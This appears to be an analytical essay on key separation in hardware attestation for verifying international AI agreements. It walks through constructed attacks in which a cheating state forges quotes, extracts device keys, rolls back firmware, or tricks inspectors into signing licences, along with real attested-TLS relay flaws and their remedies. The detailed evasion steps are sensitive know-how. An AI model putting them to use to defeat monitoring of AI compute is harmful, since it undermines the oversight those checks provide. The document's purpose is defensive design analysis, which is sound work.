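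Ed25519ctx is a variant of the EdDSA signature scheme that Josefsson and Liusvaara specified in 2017 in RFC 8032. It includes the context both in the hash $e$ and in the function that produces the signing nonce $w$. Both are necessary. Suppose a designer added a label only to $e$, and the device signed the same $m$ once as a quote and once as a log head. Both signatures would have the same $w$, as in Babylon's code. In the group of order 11, with $x = 3$, $w = 5$ and hash values 4 and 7, the signatures contain $5 + 4 \cdot 3 = 6$ and $5 + 7 \cdot 3 = 4$ modulo 11. Anyone who sees them can compute

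$$x = \frac{6 - 4}{4 - 7} = \frac{2}{8} = 3 \pmod{11}.$$

A label intended to separate two uses would have revealed the signing key. The proof above applies only when the device passes the complete labelled string to the signature scheme as the message, which this design doesn't do.

ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2024, accepts a context of up to 255 bytes. As in Ed25519ctx, the context is an input to the verifying function and need not be part of the transmitted message. The verifier supplies the context it expects, and the check fails if the signer used a different one. This is safer than the TPM's arrangement, in which the marker is part of the signed message and the verifier's software must check it separately.

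But a context separates two applications only if they use different ones. ML-DSA's default is the empty string, and the internet standard for ML-DSA certificates uses this default. If another application leaves the context empty, only the format of its messages can keep them from being mistaken for certificates.

### How labels fail

Labels protect a key only if every program that signs with it uses them. One old program that signs bare strings can defeat the scheme, since an attacker can ask it to sign a string that begins with the label of another use. SPDM could have this problem, because versions 1.0 and 1.1 did not have the 100-byte prefix. A treaty device that still supported those versions under the same key would need a separate argument that nothing it signs in the old format can begin with the new prefix. RFC 8032 warns against using contexts only where they happen to be available,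 and recommends that every signature scheme permitted for a purpose support them.

Labels can also fail to protect a key when a device offers raw signing, which means it signs any bytes or digest it receives without checking what they mean. If the device receives only $H(\text{Encode}(\ell, m))$, the host has already chosen the label, and the device can't tell which one it is. The TPM's tickets address this problem for restricted keys. ML-DSA can lose its protection in the same way, because the standard allows a separate module to compute the digest that combines the context with the message. A device that accepts such digests from its host would sign under whatever context the host had chosen.

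Joining a label directly to a message can also be ambiguous. The label "log" with the message "head 7" gives the same string as the label "loghead" with the message " 7". Putting the label's length before the label fixes this, and Ed25519ctx and ML-DSA both use one byte for the length. Making all labels the same length also works.

Finally, a verifier might fail to check the label. The quote-checking programs that ignored the TPM's marker had this flaw, and the signing device could not prevent it. Under a treaty, each state would presumably write or at least inspect its own verifying software, so the flaw might be in one state's program but not the other's. The two states could then disagree about whether a message was valid.

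### Separate keys from one root secret

As the earlier simulation argument showed, a protocol with an independent key normally gives an attacker no help against another protocol. A device doesn't have to store many secrets to get this benefit. It can derive each one from a root secret $R$ with a function $F$ and a label:

$$k_{\text{quote}} = F(R, \text{"quote key"}), \quad k_{\text{log}} = F(R, \text{"log key"}), \quad r_i = F(R, \text{"salt"}, i).$$

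$F$ must be pseudorandom, meaning that nobody without $R$ can distinguish its outputs from independent random values. An attack that works against the derived keys must therefore also work against independent ones. Otherwise, someone could use the difference in its success to distinguish $F$ from a random function. HKDF, a widely used derivation function, has an input field for such labels.

Derived keys therefore also rely on labels, but only one small component of the device has to use them correctly, whereas labelled messages require every signing program and every verifier to do so. The device must never return $F(R, \cdot)$ for a label that the caller chooses, and nothing else may use $R$. The invented treaty chip could follow this rule by deriving its quote key, log key and salts as above. If the signing nonces came from the separate keys, this would also prevent a salt from equalling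 a nonce.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another specification of the Trusted Computing Group, makes keys depend on the software that uses them. After each reset, a small fixed circuit or program in the chip hashes the first piece of changeable software, $c_1$, and combines the hash with $R$. It then blocks access to $R$ until the next reset. Each piece of software does the same for the next one:

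$$s_1 = F(R, H(c_1)), \qquad s_2 = F(s_1, H(c_2)), \qquad \dots$$

Software $c_1$ receives $s_1$, computes $s_2$, erases $s_1$ and starts $c_2$, which derives its keys from $s_2$. If anyone changes a single byte of $c_2$, $c_1$ computes a different $s_2$, so all the keys derived from it change.

Giving each firmware version its own key, as DICE does, would deal with the risk that old firmware poses to a shared key. Suppose version 4 of a chip's monitoring firmware has a flawed signing function and version 5 repairs it. With one permanent key, a prover that reinstalled version 4 could use the flaw to sign messages that appeared to come from version 5. Under DICE, version 4 has no access to version 5's key, and the verifier can stop accepting version 4's key.

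The protection works in only one direction along the chain. A flaw in $c_1$ exposes $s_1$, and an attacker can use $s_1$ to compute the keys of any later software whose hash it knows. Two programs that run in the same layer can also access the same secret, so they still need labels or further derived keys.

Every firmware update also creates new keys that the verifier has never seen. DICE designs usually handle this with a more stable identity key, which the early software derives. The identity key signs a certificate for each new key, which includes the hash of the firmware that will hold that new key. The inspectorate then has to register only one identity key per chip. But the identity key must sign only these certificates, so the designer still has to strictly limit the use of one key.

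### Restrictions in certificates

A certificate can state what its key is for. The standard format for internet certificates has one field for broad functions, such as signing data or encrypting keys, and another for purposes such as identifying a server or signing software. A verifier can use these fields to reject a software signature made with a web server's key.

Only verifiers enforce the restriction. A chip whose certificate permits only quotes can still sign a log head if its commands allow it, and the signature will be mathematically valid. The purpose categories can also be too broad. In DROWN, the web server and the mail server both had certificates for identifying a server, so a browser could check the purpose field correctly and find nothing wrong. A treaty would have to define its own purposes, including separate ones for quotes and log heads, and both states' software would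 have to enforce them.

### Official guidance and its limits

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (revised by Elaine Barker in 2020) contains the best-known official rule, which is that a key should generally have only one purpose, such as encryption, key wrapping or digital signatures. It gives three reasons: one use of a key may weaken another, a stolen key does less damage if it has fewer uses, and different uses may require keeping the key for different lengths of time.

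"Digital signatures" is a single purpose on this list, so a chip that signed both quotes and log heads with the same key could comply with the rule. NIST also permits a single key where one process provides several services, as when a signature shows both who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Patton and Shrimpton point out that it is often unclear what counts as a distinct functionality. If treaty negotiators wrote only "each key shall have one purpose", they would not settle the most important question, which is what counts as one purpose. They would also need to list the message types and the key that signs each one.

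Extra keys need little storage, even if they are larger post-quantum keys. An ML-DSA public key at the middle security level takes 1,952 bytes, so the inspectorate would need only about 4 gigabytes to store two extra keys for each of a million chips.

Having to certify each key is a more serious drawback. Patton and Shrimpton note that certificate authorities allow people to use a web server's signing key in other protocols, and that many do so to avoid paying to certify another key. In a treaty, the difficulty would be mainly political. Two states that distrust each other would have to agree, for each type of key, who certifies it, what it may sign, how long it lasts and who can revoke it. They would also have to decide what happens when one key fails. If someone extracts a chip's quote key, for example, the inspectorate might want to keep relying on log heads from the same chip, while the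 prover might argue that all evidence from that chip is worthless. A single key simplifies this decision, but only because revoking it invalidates everything.

### Two keys, one device?

When one key signs both quotes and log heads, the verifier knows that both came from the same device, assuming the key has not leaked. Separate keys remove this assurance, so the verifier needs another way to get it.

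In this constructed example, a prover wants to train a forbidden model on chip A and has a spare chip B that stays idle. When it registers A with the inspectorate, it submits A's quote key together with B's log key. The inspectorate then receives genuine quotes showing that A runs approved firmware and genuine log heads from B showing no training. It never receives A's own log, which records the training. The prover hides the training without forging a signature, misusing a key or opening a chip.

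The obvious repair is to include the device's public log key in each quote. The host must not be able to choose this value, or it could insert B's key again. Even if the firmware inserts the correct key, the quote shows only that the device named that key, not that the matching private key exists nowhere else. This difference mattered in a vulnerability disclosed in 2026.

### The attested TLS flaw of 2026

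Attested TLS combines a quote with an encrypted connection, so a client knows what software is running at the other end before it sends any secrets. A hardware or firmware key signs the quote, while the software in the protected virtual machine generates a separate TLS key for the connection.

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how their product, Cocos AI, linked the two. Cocos AI lets several parties compute on their combined data inside a protected virtual machine. For each connection, it worked as follows:

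1. The client sends a 64-byte random challenge in its opening message.
2. The server software generates a new TLS key pair and hashes the public key together with the challenge.
3. The hardware signs a quote that contains this hash.
4. The server puts the quote into a certificate for the new key and signs the TLS handshake with the private key.
5. The client checks the quote, recomputes the hash and verifies the handshake signature.

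The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the design tied the quote to the temporary TLS key but not to the TLS channel. An attacker between client and server who had obtained the private key could forward the client's challenge to the real server and receive a certificate with a valid quote. The attacker could then complete the handshake with the client, using their own Diffie-Hellman value and signing with the stolen key. All the client's checks would succeed, and the client would send its data to the attacker.

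The attacker must first extract the private key, which according to NVD is possible through physical access to the server or through side-channel and similar attacks on the processor. This would be difficult because each connection has a new key, which the attacker would have to extract in time to answer the client. The flaw is not a cross-protocol attack in the sense defined earlier, because the two protocols did not share a key and the attacker has to steal one. The designers correctly kept the two keys separate, but the link between them failed.

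How serious the flaw is depends mainly on how likely such a theft is. Miladinovic and colleagues maintain that the protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the protected machine, but accept that it should not have depended on that one assumption. Sardar (2026), one of the three researchers who found the flaw, wrote in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that this kind of attestation gives "a false sense of security". That seems too strong, since the attestation quote does stop an attacker who can't obtain the TLS key. His criticism is more convincing when the attacker owns the machine, as the prover in a treaty would.

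The TLS key is also easier to obtain than the key that signs quotes. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in the working draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, explain that on AMD processors, firmware derives the quote key from secrets unique to the chip, whereas the TLS key normally comes from the random number generator of ordinary software inside the virtual machine. The firmware signs whatever value that software supplies without interpreting it, so a valid quote can't show that the TLS key was unpredictable or that only one machine holds it. If the software generated the key badly, an attacker might not have to read it from memory. The draft mentions a fault that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success, but does not claim that anyone has exploited it against attested TLS.

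### Other ways of linking a quote to a connection

The researchers used ProVerif, an automated protocol checker, to test seven ways of linking a quote to a TLS connection during the handshake, and found relay attacks on all seven. Some of these links were weaker than the one in Cocos AI. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes a design in which the quote contains only a random value from the client's opening message. An attacker can forward that value to a genuine machine and return the resulting quote without stealing anything. Sardar reports that Meta's system for private AI processing used this link, and that a security audit by Trail of Bits did not find the problem. As with SPDM, researchers found what reviewers had missed by formally modelling the combined protocol.

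In version 0.9.0, Cocos AI moved the quote to a point after the handshake. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, give the new value inside it as

$$\text{Hash}(\text{public key} \,\|\, \text{Export}(\text{label}, \text{challenge})),$$

where Export is a TLS function that derives a value from the secrets of the current session. An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the server. The exported values differ, so the client rejects a quote made for the other session even if the attacker has the server's private key. Oina and Miladinovic say that this eliminates a significant class of relay attacks. The reasoning is sound, but it would be premature to consider the product safe. Sardar and colleagues list two further advisories that Cocos AI published in August 2026, both with a severity of 9.1 out of 10.

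*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes putting a hash of the server's Diffie-Hellman value $Y = g^y$ into the quote, with a label for the server's role and the name of the group. The label ensures that nobody can mistake a server's value for one in another role. Because $Y$ is public, anyone could copy it into their own quote without knowing $y$, so the system also watches the machine's connections and attests a value only if an active local TLS connection has produced it. The system still relies on approved software to keep $y$ secret. Sardar and colleagues argue that only a secret shared by client and server can prevent relaying, so they would probably consider a link made from public data insufficient.

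### Identifying the machine

A quote can be correctly linked to a connection and still come from the wrong machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes diversion attacks, in which an attacker redirects a client to a different machine, and attributes them to unclear ideas about what "identity" means in attested TLS. Versions of the confidential computing product Contrast before 1.16.0 had a related flaw, according to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). They accepted any valid quote with the expected software and firmware, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who had broken into one of their own machines and could intercept network traffic could therefore impersonate any other machine.

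The same mistake in a treaty would be very damaging, because a prover that opened a single chip could produce false quotes for its entire stock. *TEE Anchor* proposes to counter both diversion and relay attacks by proving which organisation a machine belongs to. That helps a customer who trusts the organisation, but an inspectorate would learn only that the machine belonged to the state it was inspecting.

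A treaty verifier would need the identity of the individual chip. In probably the safest design, the early software of a DICE chip derives both the quote key and the log key, and the identity key certifies them in a single document. The chip must then hold both private keys, because the certifying software has just created them. That software must not certify keys that come from outside. Each quote could also include the latest log head. The inspectorate would compare it with the log it had received, which would expose the exchange of chips A and B even if someone had registered the wrong log key.

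### Choosing between the remedies

Labels add less overhead and keep messages tied to one device, while separate keys limit the damage from a stolen key and let the verifier retire one function without the others. Labels fail if a signer omits them, and separate keys fail if a verifier accepts either key for both kinds of message. Using both adds little overhead beyond that of separate keys alone, and either can then make up for a mistake in the other.

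Sharing keys also rules out some shortcuts in security proofs. For SPDM, Cremers and colleagues could not use any of the published theorems for combining protocol proofs, because the protocol's modes share keys, message records and other state.

Neither remedy covers everything, as SPDM's mode switch showed. The table applies the two remedies to the four mechanisms of cross-protocol attack:

| Mechanism | Labels | Separate keys |
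|---|---|---|
| A message valid in two protocols (Threema, ALPACA) | Effective if every signer adds the label and every verifier checks it | Effective if verifiers accept each key for only one use |
| An oracle (DROWN, the TPM's Diffie-Hellman commands) | Effective against an oracle that signs only labelled messages, but not against decryption or bare exponentiation | Effective, unless the verifier also accepts the oracle's key for the target protocol |
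| Shared session state (SPDM's mode switch) | Not effective alone; the device must also check the mode or separate the stored state | Not effective if only the long-term keys are separate |
| Shared randomness (a salt that is also a signing nonce) | Effective only if the label goes into the function that generates the random value | Not effective if both schemes still take the value from the same source |

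## How a cheating state could exploit a shared device key

Labels and separate keys are easy to add, but designers will use them only if they realise that a device needs them. The published proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly describe which messages a chip should sign, and often don't specify which key should sign each one. This is normal at an early stage and doesn't mean that anyone intends to reuse keys.

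### What the proposals say about keys

Baker and colleagues come closest to a specification in their appendix on workload certificates. The chip's system software may sign a count of the certificates as well as the certificates. To check that a chip has run without interruption, the verifier can send it an encrypted password when it boots, which the chip keeps in memory and returns later. So the chip has to sign at least two kinds of message and decrypt the password. Baker and colleagues don't specify whether the chip uses one key for all of this. They do discuss how to generate keys when nobody trusts the chip's designer and how to revoke stolen ones, but those are different problems from key sharing.

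Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme by the company EQTY Lab in which the roles are clearer. Keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software that the machine loads first. They also sign a session key, which signs any data or code loaded later. Petrie and Aarne add that if a workload passes an automatic check, the session key could sign a certificate confirming this.

The session key would then sign both the developer's own files and verdicts on the developer's compliance. If the software signed files without labeling them as files, a developer could load a "training file" containing the exact text of a compliance certificate, and the signature would make it a valid certificate. Petrie and Aarne don't give message formats, so we can't tell from their outline whether this attack would work.

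Petrie and Aarne's design for encrypted traffic between chips raises a similar question about key reuse. Each device receives other devices' session keys encrypted under its own public key. Each device could also occasionally sign a hash of its earlier hashes "using the private key", to make it harder for a compromised device to fake another's traffic. Read literally, this means that one key pair both decrypts and signs, though Petrie and Aarne may well have had two key pairs in mind. Such reuse was disastrous in DROWN but is provably safe for some pairs of schemes.

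*KNOX* (2026), a design for testing generative models under regulatory supervision, uses separate keys for attestation and for signing run records. At startup, the software generates a signing key inside a protected virtual machine and puts the public key into a hardware quote. The new key then signs the record of each run. This is meant to save time, because an ordinary signature is faster to produce than a hardware quote, but it also means the hardware key signs only the quote, not the run records.

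Other proposals are less detailed. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that prove their location, and consider protecting the chip's private key the main security issue, since anyone who extracted it could fake the location. They don't say in that outline whether the chip would use the key for anything else. Koopmanschap and Barten treat on-chip verification as a single category, so their comparison doesn't separate chips with one key from chips with several.

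The hypothetical treaty chip signs both quotes and log heads with one device key, and it derives that key and the commitment salts from one root secret. The three attacks on it below are constructed examples, and each adds an implementation detail that the original description left open.

### A log head that is really a quote

The chip boots only approved firmware, but the state can load other programs on top of it, and the quote covers all of them. The treaty requires one of these programs to be a monitor, which takes snapshots of the weights and keeps the log. Once an hour, the monitor sends the latest log head to the firmware's log service, which accepts any 32 bytes and signs them with the device key. The quote command uses the same signing routine, so it hashes the quote to 32 bytes and signs the hash. The designers thought the log service was safe because only the monitor would use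 it.

The state loads a forbidden training program in place of the monitor and proceeds as follows:

1. It receives the inspectorate's challenge and writes a quote containing it, with the monitor's measurements copied from an earlier honest quote.
2. It hashes this quote and submits the 32 bytes to the log service as a log head.
3. It sends the inspectorate the false quote with the signature that the chip returned.

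The inspectorate sees the right challenge, approved measurements and a valid signature, so it wrongly concludes that the monitor is running. It also receives a log head every hour, because the log service will sign the head of an invented log too. The design was circular because the monitor was supposed to prevent misuse of the log service, and the quote was supposed to show that the monitor was present, but anyone who could misuse the log service could forge the quote.

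The best remedy is for the firmware to compute log heads itself. It would accept log entries, extend the hash chain and sign the result with a label and a counter, much as a TPM adds its marker to everything it composes. A label added outside the firmware would achieve nothing, as with any raw signing. Signing the log with a separate key would protect the quote, provided that the inspectorate's software rejects quotes signed with the log key. The log would still be worthless, but a genuine quote would show that the monitor was missing.

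A location check could create the same weakness. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world measure how quickly a chip responds. Because speed matters, a designer might have the chip sign each server's random challenge directly. The state controls the cables, so it could send the chip the hash of a false quote as if it were a challenge.

### An opened commitment that reveals the key

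The invented chip computes the salt of commitment number $i$ as $F(R, i)$, where $R$ is the root secret. Suppose it also computes the signing nonce of signature number $j$ as $F(R, j)$, using a separate counter. Both counters start at 1, so commitment 40 and signature 40 depend on the same secret value. In the earlier example of a salt that was also a signing nonce, the device had to sign and commit to the same digest. Here the contents don't matter, and the state only needs to match the numbers:

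1. It keeps a numbered copy of everything the chip signs, which is easy because all these messages pass through its hands.
2. It has the chip commit to the weights of a harmless model, as commitment 40.
3. It has the chip open the commitment, perhaps for a routine demonstration, and receives the salt.
4. It takes signature 40, which might be a log head from the chip's second day, subtracts the salt and divides by the signature's hash value. The result is the device key.

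The state can now sign quotes and log heads on an ordinary computer. The inspectorate continues to receive approved measurements, an unbroken log and prompt answers to its challenges, whatever the chip is doing. It may also believe that the chip is in a declared data centre when the chip is somewhere else. But the forged log has to continue from the last log head that the inspectorate received before the theft.

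Using separate keys for quotes and log heads would not have prevented this. If each key has its own signature counter but the signing nonces for both come from $F(R, j)$, opening commitment 40 reveals both keys. The design needs distinct labels in the input to $F$, one for salts and one for each key's signing nonces.

Adding the labels later won't secure a key that has already leaked. The chip would need a new device key, and the inspectorate would have to treat as unproven every message signed with the old key since the first opening. The inspectorate may not be able to tell when, or whether, the state noticed the flaw.

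### Old firmware that still has the key

Suppose the inspectorate discovers the flaw in the log service and approves version 2 of the firmware, which computes log heads itself and labels every message. The device key depends only on the root secret, so it stays the same and the inspectorate doesn't have to register millions of new public keys. But version 1 can still use that key, and the inspectorate's signature approving version 1 remains valid.

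The state runs its forbidden training program under version 2. When a challenge arrives, it does the following:

1. It saves its work and restarts the chip with version 1.
2. It writes a false quote in the new format, with the new label and the measurements of version 2 and the monitor, and has the old log service sign the hash.
3. It sends the quote, restarts the chip with version 2 and resumes training.

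The inspectorate receives a correctly labelled quote and concludes that the chip is running the repaired firmware and the monitor. The label doesn't prevent this because version 1 signs the digest without seeing the text behind it. The state loses little from the interruption, because large training runs have to survive frequent failures anyway. Petrie and Aarne mention that one of Meta's runs had 466 interruptions in 54 days.

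Some proposed safeguards would miss this attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip's regular licence could specify a minimum firmware version. But the state needs version 1 only to sign one message, not to train anything, and a chip without a valid licence might still sign it. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The counter wouldn't advance during this attack, because version 1 is properly signed.

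Rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne also recommend, would stop the attack because the chip keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and won't boot older firmware. The randomly timed queries that Baker and colleagues propose would also make the attack harder, since the chip must answer quickly and a restart takes much longer than an ordinary reply.

Another remedy is to change the key whenever the firmware changes, as DICE does. *SoK* (2022), a survey of trusted execution environments, notes that a hierarchy of attestation keys can reflect software updates in this way.

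AMD's server processors are an example of this remedy and its limits. Early versions of AMD's system for protected virtual machines signed attestation reports with one static key. AMD then introduced a versioned key, derived through a one-way hash function so that older firmware can't compute the keys of newer firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* defeats this protection on the first generation of chips that used it. The attack runs code on the chip's security processor and extracts the seed from which the versioned keys are derived, so proof of an update no longer shows that the chip is secure.

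### Would a state simply extract the key?

A critic could reply that a government able to spend billions on data centres would pay a laboratory to extract the device key, and then sign whatever it liked, rather than exploit flawed log services.

Recent research supports the critic. The attacks on trusted execution environments disclosed in 2025 use an interposer, a device inserted between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* explains that the affected processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An attacker who can watch or redirect memory traffic can exploit this to extract secrets. *πCreds* (2026), a design for privacy-preserving credentials, calls this way of extracting attestation keys practical and concludes that it "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

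However, a state that wants to stay in the treaty must cheat without being caught, and installing an interposer means opening the machine. On treaty hardware, the state would have to get through an enclosure that inspectors can examine. The risk depends on how many chips the state opens. According to Aarne and Petrie, breaking rules on AI development would require compromising many chips, although one might be enough to smuggle out a model.

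Their formula for random testing at the factory can also be applied to inspections in the field. If inspectors examine a fraction $p$ of the chips and always recognise a broken enclosure, they catch a state that has opened $n$ chips with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If inspectors examine one chip in a thousand, the probability that they find at least one chip the state has opened is 63% if it has opened 1,000 and over 99.99% if it has opened 10,000. The same inspections would not detect the three constructed attacks, because the state uses only the chip's normal commands. A program that works on one chip will also work on every other chip with the same firmware.

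Exploiting the key would also be easier to keep secret than physical tampering. Baker and colleagues note that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Opening thousands of enclosures would take a large staff, while a few engineers could run a program. If inspectors discovered the program, the state could blame a software error. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about companies, which might prefer firmware vulnerabilities because they offer plausible deniability.

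The critic is still right in some cases. The attack on AMD's chips needed only software, so a state could extract the key without touching an enclosure. Extraction is also attractive if inspections are rare or the state can reseal what it has opened. Petrie and Aarne mention that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. A state that helped manufacture the chip might have kept a copy of the key from the start. A single stolen key is enough if the inspectorate doesn't check which chip a quote came from.

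If a treaty had to rely on today's chips, I'd therefore spend most of the money on protecting the keys from theft. Labels would still be worth adding, because they cost almost nothing and are hard to add later to firmware burned into a chip. As enclosures improve, attacks through normal commands will also become more attractive relative to stealing keys.

### Evidence that doesn't rely on the device key

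All three attacks let the state send false messages about a chip that is doing real work. The chip still uses electricity, and it usually has to send its results somewhere.

An external power meter would quickly expose a state that claimed a chip was idle while it was training. The meter would be much less useful if the state claimed the chip was answering customers' questions, which also uses a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying a state's workloads from measurements such as power use would be difficult, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

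They find limits on network connections more promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside, fast enough to answer questions but too slow to join a larger training run. This limit restricts what the chips can do even if their quotes are false, as long as inspectors can make sure nobody adds a faster cable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes to record a cluster's traffic without relying on the AI chips' signatures. A gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves the cluster and sends the hashes to the verifier. Passive optical splitters let each side check the other's equipment, so they don't need a processor that both trust. The verifier can later demand the data behind a random selection of hashes and have a secure facility check whether the declared model produced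 the recorded outputs. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 such checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A stolen device key wouldn't help the state, because the state couldn't use it to change hashes that the verifier already has.

The gateway monitors only traffic between the cluster and the outside world, so a state could train a forbidden model and keep it inside the cluster without being detected. The state could also hide data in small variations in a model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Nobody has yet tested the full design in practice.

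Inspectors could also re-run a sample of the declared work. With a forged device signature, the state can produce certificates that account for every hour of computing, but it must also supply inputs and results that match them. Doing the declared work would use up the hours it wanted to hide, and if it skips the work, a re-run may reveal the mismatch. If doubts remain after all these checks, the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe allows for switching the hardware off and continuously verifying that it stays off.

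### When several checks count as one

A leaked device key should defeat only one of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification, the one built into the AI chip, if the other layers have their own equipment and keys. Within that layer, Baker and colleagues suggest combining several checks "for extra assurances", such as counting certificates, adding up computing time and making chips exchange certificates for permission to continue. These checks protect against different tricks, but all rely on the chip's signed messages. If a single device key signs those messages, anyone who can forge its signature can defeat every check.

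To see how much this matters, suppose a verifier combines four checks, each with a 10% chance of missing a violation for reasons unrelated to the key. If they fail independently, all four miss it once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the state can forge signatures under a key they share. The probability that all four fail is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.0501.$$

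The numbers are invented, but the first term sets a minimum risk that no further check using the same key can reduce. One check that doesn't use the key would help the verifier much more, cutting the overall risk to about 2.5% even if it missed half of all violations.

It may not be obvious that two checks share a key. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining measurements of memory, network traffic and power, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them to avoid detection. This is true of an attacker who tampers with the measurements, but if the guarantee processor combines them into one signed certificate, an attacker with the processor's key can forge the certificate without touching the sensors.

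To find such connections, an inspectorate could list what the state would have to defeat in order to falsify each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What the state would have to defeat |
|---|---|
| Quote, log head or signed certificate count | The device key |
| Power reading signed by the chip | The device key or the sensor |
| Reading from an external power meter | The meter, its seal and any key it uses |
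| Traffic hashes recorded by the verifier | The gateway or the physical monitoring of the cables |
| Re-run of declared work | The selection of samples or the facility that re-runs them |

Separate keys appear on such a list as separate secrets, but the list must also include any secrets they depend on. In KNOX, for example, someone who steals the signing key for one run can forge records only under that key, while someone who steals the hardware key can certify new signing keys and fabricate as many runs as they like.

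Aarne and Petrie propose a more thorough separation for states that don't trust each other. Each side would supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if their outputs didn't match. If the processors also had separate keys, a state that stole one key would still need the other. But both processors would implement the same specification. If it included a log service that signed any 32 bytes, a state could submit the hash of a false quote to both processors, and both would sign it.

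## Inspector keys with more than one job

The prover can easily attack a device key because the chip is in the prover's own building. An inspector key is normally in another country, out of the prover's reach. But an inspectorate signs many messages at the prover's request, and the prover writes part of their content. If the key that signs them also has another job, the prover may get a signature that is also valid for that job and far more useful to the prover there.

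### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has a signed operating licence. The chip's owner can deliver the licence as a file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed adding an early version of this scheme to exported chips through firmware updates and linking each operating licence to the terms of an export licence.

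*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. In its example, the allowance is $10^{15}$ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in just under eight days. The chip checks that the licence is for that chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then counts down the allowance and stops at zero.

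The chip has to store the last licence number in memory that its owner can't rewrite. For chips without such memory, Petrie suggests that each chip generate a request containing random data when it starts. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, which signs it and sends it back.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) bases a hardware design on such requests. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits, each of which controls an essential operation. Every circuit generates a 128-bit random number and stops working unless it regularly receives a licence valid for its latest number. An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

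Both designs limit what each licensing key can do. In the firmware design, the regulator's key signs licences and the manufacturer's key signs firmware. In the off-switch design, different batches of chips can have different licensing keys, so someone who steals one can unlock only one batch. The random numbers reach the regulator through the chip's owner, who could replace them with anything, but this does no harm as long as the licensing key has no other use.

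### A maintenance notice that is also a licence

The invented inspectorate described earlier uses a single inspector key for challenges, software approvals and licences. In this constructed attack, it also countersigns entries in the prover's log with that key to prove it has received them. A licence consists of an 8-byte chip number and an 8-byte expiry date. A maintenance notice, one kind of log entry, has the same format, but its date is the one until which the chip will be out of service.

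Suppose the inspectorate suspects a violation and stops licensing chip 4071. The prover responds as follows:

1. It submits a notice that chip 4071 will be out of service until 1 July.
2. The inspectorate's software files the notice and returns a signature on its 16 bytes as a receipt.
3. The prover gives the notice and the signature to the chip as a licence. The chip finds its own number, a future date and a valid signature, so it runs until 1 July.

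The inspectorate's own records now show that the chip is switched off. The prover can do the same for every other chip and send new notices each month.

If the inspectorate also countersigns log heads with the same key, the prover can get forbidden software approved. In this design, a software approval is a signature on the digest of a firmware image, and a log head is also a digest. The prover submits the digest of its own firmware as a log head, and the receipt is a valid approval of that firmware. This is worse than a false licence, because firmware can use the device key.

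Even if the inspectorate asks for the log entries and recomputes the hash before signing, the attack might still work. A log head $H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$ is also the digest of a file that starts with the previous log head and continues with the new entry. If an entry can be long enough to hold a program, and the chip ignores the first 32 bytes of a firmware file, the prover can log the program and get it approved as firmware.

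These attacks work only if the chip accepts the key that signs receipts, the inspectorate signs the prover's bytes unchanged, and the prover can choose bytes that the chip will read as a licence or approval. The inspectorate can prevent the attacks by signing only labelled messages it composes itself, such as a receipt containing a hash of the entry. A separate licensing key would also work if chips accepted no other key for licences.

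Petrie suggests that several regulators, perhaps two thirds of them, might have to sign each licence to guard against a stolen key. This would also make the maintenance trick harder, unless the regulators all use the same software to sign receipts. Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite rule, where a licence from any one of several major states is enough. No state could then switch off another's chips by itself, but the prover would have to trick only one inspectorate.

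### Reading the inspection list early

In the second constructed attack, an inspectorate visits a random sample of sites and wants to be able to prove later that it chose them in advance. It publishes a time-locked commitment to the list of sites and announces that it will sign the release string "OPEN: 2031-06-01" on that date. A BLS signature on that string is also the key that decrypts the list.

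The inspectorate uses the same BLS key to license chips with embedded off-switches, and its licences are signatures on the random numbers alone. The release string has 16 characters, so it is exactly as long as a 128-bit random number. The prover therefore needs only one request:

1. It sends the release string to the licensing server, claiming that it is a random number from one of its chips.
2. The server signs it and returns the signature as a licence.
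3. The prover decrypts the list, months before the inspections.

Suppose the list names 40 of 1,000 sites, and the prover is breaking the rules at 50 of the 1,000. A random sample of 40 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of those 50. A prover that has read the list can move the forbidden work elsewhere and reduce that chance to zero. The inspectorate might later notice readable text among its licence requests, but not if the release string also looked random.

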